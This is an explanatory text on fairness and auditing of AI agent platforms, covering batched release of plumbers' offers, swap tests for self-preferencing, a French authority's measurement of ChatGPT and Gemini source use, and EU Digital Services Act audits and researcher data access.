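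### Collecting offers and releasing them together

Stock exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, so the fastest trader wins. In a 2015 article, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this race in two investments that track the same American share index. When the price of one moved before the other, traders could profit from the difference. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each stayed about the same. Traders were paying for faster connections largely to take the same profits from each other.

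Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and processes them together at a single price. In continuous trading, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than everybody else can win every race. With batches, that advantage matters only for news that arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of an interval, which is a thousandth of the time.

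An agent platform could use the same idea to counter agents' tendency to favor the first proposal they receive. The assistant would send the tenant's request to several plumbers at once and give them ten minutes to reply. The platform would hold every offer until the deadline, then release them all together in random order. It would not set a single price as an exchange does, because the offers differ, and would only control when the assistant sees them.

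Suppose three equally good plumbers reply. One quotes €145 after two seconds, another €130 after nine seconds, and a third, who looks at the request himself, €118 after four minutes. If the assistant accepts the first offer 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, the tenant pays an average of

0.8 × €145 + 0.1 × €130 + 0.1 × €118 = €140.80

With a batch in random order, each plumber is equally likely to be at the top. If the assistant has the same preference for the first offer, each plumber gets a third of such jobs and the average price falls to €131. If the assistant compares all three offers, the tenant pays €118. So the batch gives the plumbers an equal chance even if the assistant is biased, but the tenant gets the full benefit only if the assistant compares the offers.

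An interval that applies equally to everyone can still exclude outside agents if it is too short. If Homefix answers in one second and outside agents need eight, as in the earlier example, a five-second interval would exclude every outsider. Ten minutes would admit even the plumber who answers by hand, and the wait wouldn't matter to the tenant if the repair is due by Friday. But someone with a burst pipe can't wait that long for the first offer. The operator could allow shorter intervals for emergencies, as long as users, not the operator's own plumbing firm, decide what counts as an emergency.

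Batching the offers doesn't stop the operator from reading them early and helping Homefix undercut them. To prevent this, each plumber's agent could send a digital fingerprint of its offer, a string of characters computed from the text, before the deadline and the offer itself afterward. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the price, but it shows whether the agent later changed the offer. The agent has to include a random code in the text. Otherwise, the operator could compute the fingerprint for every likely price and see which one matched.

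This arrangement needs two further rules. First, each business may send only one fingerprint. Otherwise Homefix could send fingerprints for several prices, wait to see the other offers, and then reveal whichever of its own suited it best. The same limit protects the random order. With four plumbers in the batch, Homefix has a one in four chance of being at the top, but if it entered under three names, it would have three of the six places and a one in two chance. Second, plumbers who refuse to reveal their offers must face a penalty, since a plumber who got a better job in the meantime might otherwise drop out.

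Batching works poorly for repairs that require a conversation. If one plumber asks for a photo of the tap and learns that it only needs a new washer, his quote may be much lower than the others. The assistant could send the photo to all of them and reset the deadline for quotes, but then a plumber who asks good questions gives his competitors information. For unusual jobs, it may be better to let plumbers negotiate separately, even though some will answer sooner.

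Batching stops the operator from favoring a supplier by delivering its offer first, without anyone having to judge which plumber is best. But even perfect batching doesn't control who is invited to make an offer, because that is decided before the batch begins. A plumber missing from the registry gets no request, and one whose card the orchestrator misreads may not get one either. The platform can also still attach a badge to Homefix's offer, leave a discount out of another plumber's offer, or charge a commission that the plumbers add to their prices.

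## How outsiders can audit an agent platform

A plumber who keeps losing jobs to Homefix can see the requests he received and the offers he sent, but not whether the platform delayed his offer, left his discount out of a summary, or never considered him for other jobs. The tenant usually sees even less. Finding out requires an audit, in which someone other than the people who run the system examines the operator's conduct against a stated criterion.

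### What an audit needs

An audit needs a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a consequence. The criterion defines a violation, such as ranking the operator's agent above an otherwise identical one. The evidence may be test bookings, records or program code. The auditor has to understand that evidence and should not lose money by reporting what they find. The consequence may be a fine, an order or bad publicity.

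*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) adds that an audit is structured, objective and documented. By that standard, a plumber who runs two searches and complains on a forum hasn't done an audit, even if the complaint is correct.

Auditors can get their evidence by testing the platform from outside, by inspecting it under legal powers, or by working for the operator.

Outsiders can test a platform with little more than user accounts and time. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested TikTok and Instagram with two "sockpuppets", accounts that belong to no real person. Software swiped through the feeds for more than 200 hours and saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, over 4,000 posts. The operator doesn't choose the questions in such a test and may not know that it is happening. But the tester sees only the platform's inputs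 and outputs, so a test can show that a plumber drops down the list but not why. The platform's terms may also forbid such tests.

An authority with legal powers can demand the logs, the code and the staff's emails. The European Commission gains such powers over the services it designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Euronext reports that they extend to the functions behind ChatGPT. In France, PEReN, a state center for digital expertise, covers online services that use algorithms to process content, goods or services, and the Autorité de la concurrence wants it to experiment with agents. Inspections are the best way to find out why an operator did something, but they are slow and rare. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act, which led to 15 investigations. Three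 had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

An auditor hired by the operator can come back every year, interview the staff and check every duty, but depends on the operator for payment. The first auditors under the DSA followed ISAE 3000, an international standard with roots in financial auditing. They read documents, watch procedures, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures. Solarova and colleagues object that these methods suit systems that stay the same. An approval procedure that works in March will probably still work in April, but a ranking model may have changed by then.

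### What ChatGPT and Gemini consulted

For its July 2026 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence tested ChatGPT and Gemini from the outside. From May 20 to 30, it put 550 shopping questions to them through their programming interfaces (APIs), with web search switched on. Of these, 350 were discovery questions, written as if from shoppers who hadn't chosen a product: 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels. The other 200 were follow-ups on electronics and appliances, asking for offers with prices from French retailers. Software generated the questions and people checked them. The authority recorded which websites each assistant consulted and, where possible, which it cited.

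ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 discovery questions, or 87.4 percent, but cited it only twice. The authority's annex gives the citation rate as 1.0 percent, and PPC Land repeats that figure. But two out of 350 is 0.6 percent, so the authority seems to have divided by 200.

It seems to have made the opposite mistake with the follow-up questions. According to the annex, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 48.9 percent of them, which is 171 divided by 350. But there were only 200 follow-up questions, so the correct figure is 85.5 percent. In the same table, ChatGPT consulted the retailer Darty for 19.4 percent of follow-up questions but cited it for 26.0 percent, which would mean that it often cited a site it hadn't consulted. Dividing by 200 raises the consultation figure to 34 percent. Outsiders can check these percentages because the annex prints the counts next to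 them and the authority has published its data and code.

Gemini relied on other sites, most often YouTube for discovery questions (19.4 percent) and the price comparison site Idealo for follow-up questions (87 percent). ChatGPT consulted Idealo for only 16 percent of follow-up questions, after the same correction. Part of the difference may come from language, since ChatGPT often searched in English when asked in French. Gemini's interface returned no citations, so the test can't show whether Gemini also fails to cite most of what it reads.

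The Reddit result means that ChatGPT's citations give shoppers a poor idea of where it looked. The result doesn't show how much Reddit influenced the answers, because an assistant can open a page and ignore it.

Strictly speaking, the French test was a measurement rather than an audit, because the authority didn't check the assistants against a rule, such as one requiring them to cite every site they consult. Google's Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google also owns, more than twice as often as ChatGPT did. This could be self-preferencing, or YouTube may simply have useful product reviews. The test can't separate these explanations because it included no identical site with a different owner.

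The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant and don't amount to findings. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 306 and 2. A more serious problem is that the generated questions may not resemble what French shoppers ask, and generating more of them wouldn't settle whether they do. The apps may also behave differently from the APIs. Gemini's website, for example, seems to use more of Google's own services. The method will stop working once assistants read merchants' catalogs directly instead of searching the web.

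### How many choices a test needs

A tester can use the swap test to find out whether a platform favors its own agents. The tester moves the operator's label back and forth between two identical plumbing agents and counts how often the labeled one gets the job. A neutral platform should pick the labeled agent half the time.

The number of choices required depends on how small a bias the tester wants to detect:

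n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the neutral share, 0.5, and p₁ is the share worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of accusing a neutral platform to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a biased one. If the operator's agent really gets 60 percent of the jobs, the formula gives

n = (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.1² ≈ 194

A share of 52 percent takes about 4,900 choices, because a bias one fifth as large requires roughly 25 times as many.

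Small biases can be worth a lot of money. If a platform makes a million such close choices a year, a 52 percent share gives the operator's firm 20,000 more jobs than an even split, worth €1 million at a profit of €50 per job. A plumber could make 194 test requests in a free weekend, but not 4,900.

The 5 percent risk of a false alarm applies to each test, so someone who tests 20 trades on a neutral platform should expect about one. Testers should decide in advance which trades to test and how many requests to send, and publish all their results, including those that show no bias.

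Outsiders also face a practical obstacle, because they can list two identical agents but can't register one as the operator's own unless the operator cooperates or an authority orders it to. Otherwise, a tester can only compare Homefix with the independent firm most like it, and Homefix can then answer that its plumbers are better.

### What makes a test less reliable

The formula assumes independent choices, and 194 requests from one account on one afternoon probably aren't. If the assistant remembers that the account booked Homefix the first time, it may keep suggesting Homefix, and the later choices add little information. When each account makes m choices, and r is the correlation between choices from the same account, the tester has to multiply the required number by

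1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten choices per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the tester needs 369 choices instead of 194. Using a new account for each request avoids the problem, but a new account has no history, so the platform may treat it differently from a regular customer's account.

Platforms also change during a test. If the operator replaces its model halfway through, the result is an average of two systems and may describe neither. Alternating the labels throughout at least keeps the update from affecting one label more than the other, and the tester can compare the results by date. Even so, the findings may soon be out of date. Solarova and colleagues mention that a TikTok feature for explaining recommendations, which earlier researchers had studied, no longer existed when they wrote their paper.

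Finally, the operator may recognize the test. Several hundred new accounts reporting leaking taps in the same week are fairly conspicuous, and an operator that notices them could rank honestly for those accounts alone. Testers can vary the wording, spread the requests over several weeks or recruit real customers. But a longer test is more likely to overlap with a model update, and real customers have histories that can affect their results.

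### The records an inspector would need

An inspector with legal powers can examine an operator's records instead of guessing from outside, provided the operator has kept them. Stock trading venues must keep records, but agent platforms often offer few. Dey and Viradecha tested Agentverse, the platform behind the Almanac registry, in early 2026. Developers could retrieve recent logs of the agents they hosted there, but couldn't search them or go back beyond a limited period. A plumber who noticed in June that something had gone wrong in March might find no logs from that time.

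To reconstruct a booking, an inspector would need at least five records.

| Record | What an inspector could check | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate considered, and the step at which the platform dropped it | Whether a plumber was missing before the ranking began | Reveals who was looking for work |
| The order and form in which the tenant's agent saw the offers, with times | Delayed offers, missing discounts and unequal badges | Contains competitors' prices |
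| Reasons for routing: scores, the text the model read and its output | Whether ownership or another excluded property affected the choice | May contain the tenant's conversation |
| Payments from each candidate, including commissions and advertising | Whether better placement follows higher payments | Reveals private contracts |
| Version of the rules, model and instructions in force | Whether the operator followed its own rules that day | Contains trade secrets |

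"Reasons for routing" should mean what went into the decision, not the model's explanation of it, because explanations can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34 percent of the videos these accounts received, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

If the operator has kept the model's full input and the version in use, an inspector can rerun past decisions with only the ownership labels swapped. This avoids the need to register an agent as the operator's own, which an outsider can't do. The test also can't affect requests that were already made, and a computer can rerun 4,900 of them quickly. The inspector should first rerun some with the original labels. If the results differ much from the log, the operator may have supplied a different system from the one its customers use.

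An operator could also alter the log. If it deposits a fingerprint of each day's log with a regulator, like the one that seals a plumber's offer until the deadline, it can't rewrite an old entry unnoticed. But it could still have left something out in the first place.

### What the records would cost

A request for a plumber shows where the tenant lives and when the home is empty. Requests for a doctor or a divorce lawyer reveal more. Even with names removed, a street, a date and an unusual complaint may be enough to identify someone.

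Search engines have had the same problem. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search and click data with competing search engines. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* explains that the European Commission used to decide what Google may release by how often a query occurs, but now uses thresholds based on the query's length and the entities in it, such as names. It describes the change as a real improvement with remaining weaknesses. An audit can be less risky than sharing data because inspectors can examine the records on the operator's premises and take away only the results.

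They also don't need every conversation. A random 1 percent of a million close choices is 10,000, about twice the number needed to detect a share of 52 percent. But the sample would probably miss the booking a plumber wants to complain about. An operator could therefore keep short, coded entries for all requests, keep the full text for a sample, and save the full text of a disputed booking as soon as somebody complains.

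Trade secrets are easier to protect than privacy, since an inspector can report that Homefix wins 52 percent of even contests without publishing the ranking formula. But without the formula, other people can't check the inspector's work. Solarova and colleagues had this problem when they studied the DSA audits. They could read only the public versions, so they could assess the work the auditors described but couldn't verify that it had been done.

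### What audits under the Digital Services Act have found

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit. The first 19 services published their reports at the end of 2024, and 23 did so a year later.

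In the second round, 19 of the 23 received a negative opinion overall. Failures on individual duties were far less common. According to KPMG, itself one of the auditors, negative opinions on these duties fell from 11 to 6 percent, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. A few failures were evidently enough to make the overall opinion negative. Overall opinions are hard to compare across platforms. X didn't fail a single duty but got a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating it so extensively, while Facebook and Instagram, also under investigation, got no overall opinion.

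No service received a negative opinion on recommender systems, the part of the Act closest to an agent platform's ranking. There are reasons to doubt that the auditors tested these systems thoroughly enough for this result to be reassuring. KPMG says in its own analysis that platforms still disclose too little about how they weight their ranking criteria.

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors in the first round checked one rule, that users must be able to change how a platform ranks content for them. At YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but didn't say how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY described checking that the settings existed and were easy to reach. At TikTok, KPMG said it couldn't determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period, because it didn't have evidence of every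 change to the system. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed with comparable gaps. This gives platforms a reason to prefer auditors who don't mention such limits.

Other reviews of the first round reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) criticizes auditors for appearing reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks, especially those of recommender systems.

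An auditor of an agent platform could do everything EY did at Facebook and still miss a bias toward Homefix. The platform might have a written ranking policy, a committee that approves changes and a working settings page, while its model still picks Homefix 60 percent of the time. Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, which would catch this bias. Auditors who work for the operator are also well placed to run the swap test, because they can ask for a copy of the system and change the labels in it.

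### Whether the auditors are independent

Researchers speak of "audit capture" when auditors depend so much on the platforms they audit that their judgment suffers. The best-known case under the DSA is X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

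BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. It followed advice from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. This practice leaves audits without an opinion on the duties where suspicion is strongest.

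Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X had received the harshest opinion on systemic risks. This doesn't prove that X switched to get a milder report, since the DSA lets platforms change auditors and other EU audit rules periodically require it. But other auditors could reasonably conclude that they may lose a client if they criticize it. The choice of firms is also narrow, since EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits.

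Solarova and colleagues list rotating audit firms and publicly funded audit bodies among the neglected alternatives. A simpler change would let operators keep paying but have a regulator pick the auditor. An auditor that found a platform favoring Homefix would then have no reason to fear losing next year's contract to a more lenient firm. Someone would still have to oversee the regulator's choices.

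### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a platform for publicly accessible data. Under paragraph 4, researchers approved by a national authority can request non-public data, which can include personal recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute.

The public data has turned out to be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer searched TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces for the posts their sockpuppets had seen. Up to about half of the material was missing, as were up to about 83 percent of the accompanying details. For a single Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while Meta's research interface supplied 100. Some limits allowed only about 1,000 requests a week. The study covered two accounts during two election campaigns, and both companies have since changed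 what they provide, so the exact figures may no longer hold. The Commission has reached similar conclusions. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access, and has provisionally found TikTok and Meta in breach.

Non-public data has been even harder to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on February 19, 2026. They had failed five of seven requirements, including proof that they were eligible researchers, although they worked full time at universities. One reason was that their documents weren't in an official language of Ireland, whose authority decides on requests to TikTok. They now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal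 procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

This strictness protects people, because the data can reveal their politics, health or private habits. But it favors researchers at rich institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to get funding, but need funding to have the time and legal help to apply for data.

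By May 19, 2026, national authorities had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the first came from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that wanted Google's internal data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read its AI Overviews. By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine described the group as already using its access. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expects the 2025–2026 audits to cover the new access rules too, which would require auditors to check how platforms handle such requests.

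From January 2027, the rules on audits and data access will also apply to ChatGPT. Access to public data may be of little use there, because most conversations with an assistant never become public. Non-public routing records would be far more informative, but researchers can request them only for research on systemic risks. A study of whether ChatGPT steers millions of consumers toward worse offers might qualify. A plumber who wants to know why his bookings stopped can't apply himself, because the European Commission (2025) requires applicants for non-public data to belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests.
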